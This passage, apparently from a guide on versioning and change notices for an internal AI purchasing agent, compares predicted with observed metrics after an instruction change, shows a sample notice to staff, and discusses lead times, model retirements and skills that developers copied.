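| Delivery-date questions on under 2% of requests | 3 of 230 (1.3%) | As predicted |
| Average wait under 4 hours | 1.6 hours | Shorter than predicted |
| Other questions on about 10% of requests | 9 of 230 (3.9%) | Wrong |
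| Wrong quantities in about 1% of orders | 8 of 230 (3.5%) | Wrong |

> The likely cause is that the agent applies "do not ask" to quantities too. In six of the eight wrong orders, the request was unclear and the agent guessed. Version 1.2.0 adds "Ask if the quantity is missing or unclear." The test set gains 20 requests with unclear quantities. By 24 May, we expect other questions to return to about 10% of requests and wrong quantities to about 1%. We expect the average wait to rise to between 3 and 4 hours.

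This is unlikely to be chance. If the agent still asked its other questions on 10% of requests, the probability of it asking nine or fewer in 230 requests would be about 1 in 2,000. Wang and colleagues found a similar spillover in their experiment on skills.

Without the written predictions, the team might have celebrated, because the average wait fell by three quarters and there were fewer questions, as the bad entry had claimed. But removing the delivery-date questions could not have saved that much time, so the shorter wait was a sign of a problem. The prediction for 1.2.0 is unusual because it includes a number getting worse. Anyone who later sees the wait double will learn from the log that the team intended it.

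The new version is MINOR, even though it restores earlier behaviour, because the labelling procedure allows a PATCH only for behaviour that the company had already documented. Nobody had documented that the agent asks about unclear quantities. The budget holder should now consider adding this to the mandate record as a safeguard that relies on the model.

These figures are clear because the effect was large and the team changed only one thing. If the team had also switched the model in March, the eight wrong orders would have had two possible causes. A sample of 230 requests would be too small to confirm a predicted one-point fall in the pass rate, and the author should say so in the entry.

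### Notice to dependents

The people who send requests to the agent don't need the full entry. They need to know what will be different for them, when, what the known limitations are, what they should do about it, and how long they can still use the old version. For version 1.1.0, the team could send this a week ahead:

> From 1 March, if your request has no delivery date, the purchasing agent will order standard delivery without asking for a date. It will do this even if the request sounds urgent, so please include the date if you need something by a certain day. Version 1.0.0 will stay ready as a replacement until at least 12 April, when the purchasing team will decide whether to keep the change.

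Lead time should depend on how much work the change causes for others. A week is enough if people only need to read a notice. If the team renames the order field "amount" to "total", other departments may have to rewrite software and might need two months. The harness can accept both names during that time. An urgent security fix may get no lead time, but people should still hear about it the same day.

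Anthropic's log contains a good example of a withdrawal notice. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic announced that a faster mode for Opus 4.8 would end on 30 November. It directed customers to Opus 5.5 and warned that requests for the old mode would then return an error instead of falling back to the standard speed. A month is short notice for a large company, but customers knew the date, the consequence and the alternative. The entry for 4 March 2026 is a poorer example. Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code, and users who had pinned either one were automatically moved to Opus 4.6. Those who had tested only the pinned model would have noticed an error more easily than the switch.

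A company that promises to keep an old version available can't do so after the provider retires its model, and shouldn't if the version has a serious flaw. Running two versions side by side also means testing, monitoring and approving both. For most internal agents, it is less work to run one version and keep the previous one ready for a rollback.

Notices don't reach people who have copied part of an agent. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,462 skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects. Of the 1,295 copies nobody had edited since, 40.2% had missed at least one later change to the original. Some owners may have wanted to stay on a version they knew, a form of pinning. But developers usually copy a skill without a link back to its source, and some remove the licence and authorship details, so they may not know a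 newer version exists.

If another department copies the purchasing agent's skill for choosing suppliers, the team should add that department to its notice list and put the skill's source and version number in the file. An entry about a dangerous fault should go to everyone on the list, including people whose copies now differ from the original.

The notice to suppliers should be shorter than the one to staff. It should tell them if the agent's limit falls or if the agent will stop sending a certain kind of order, but not how the safeguards work. A supplier who read that the harness now holds a second order placed on the same day could suggest placing it the next morning to avoid the hold.
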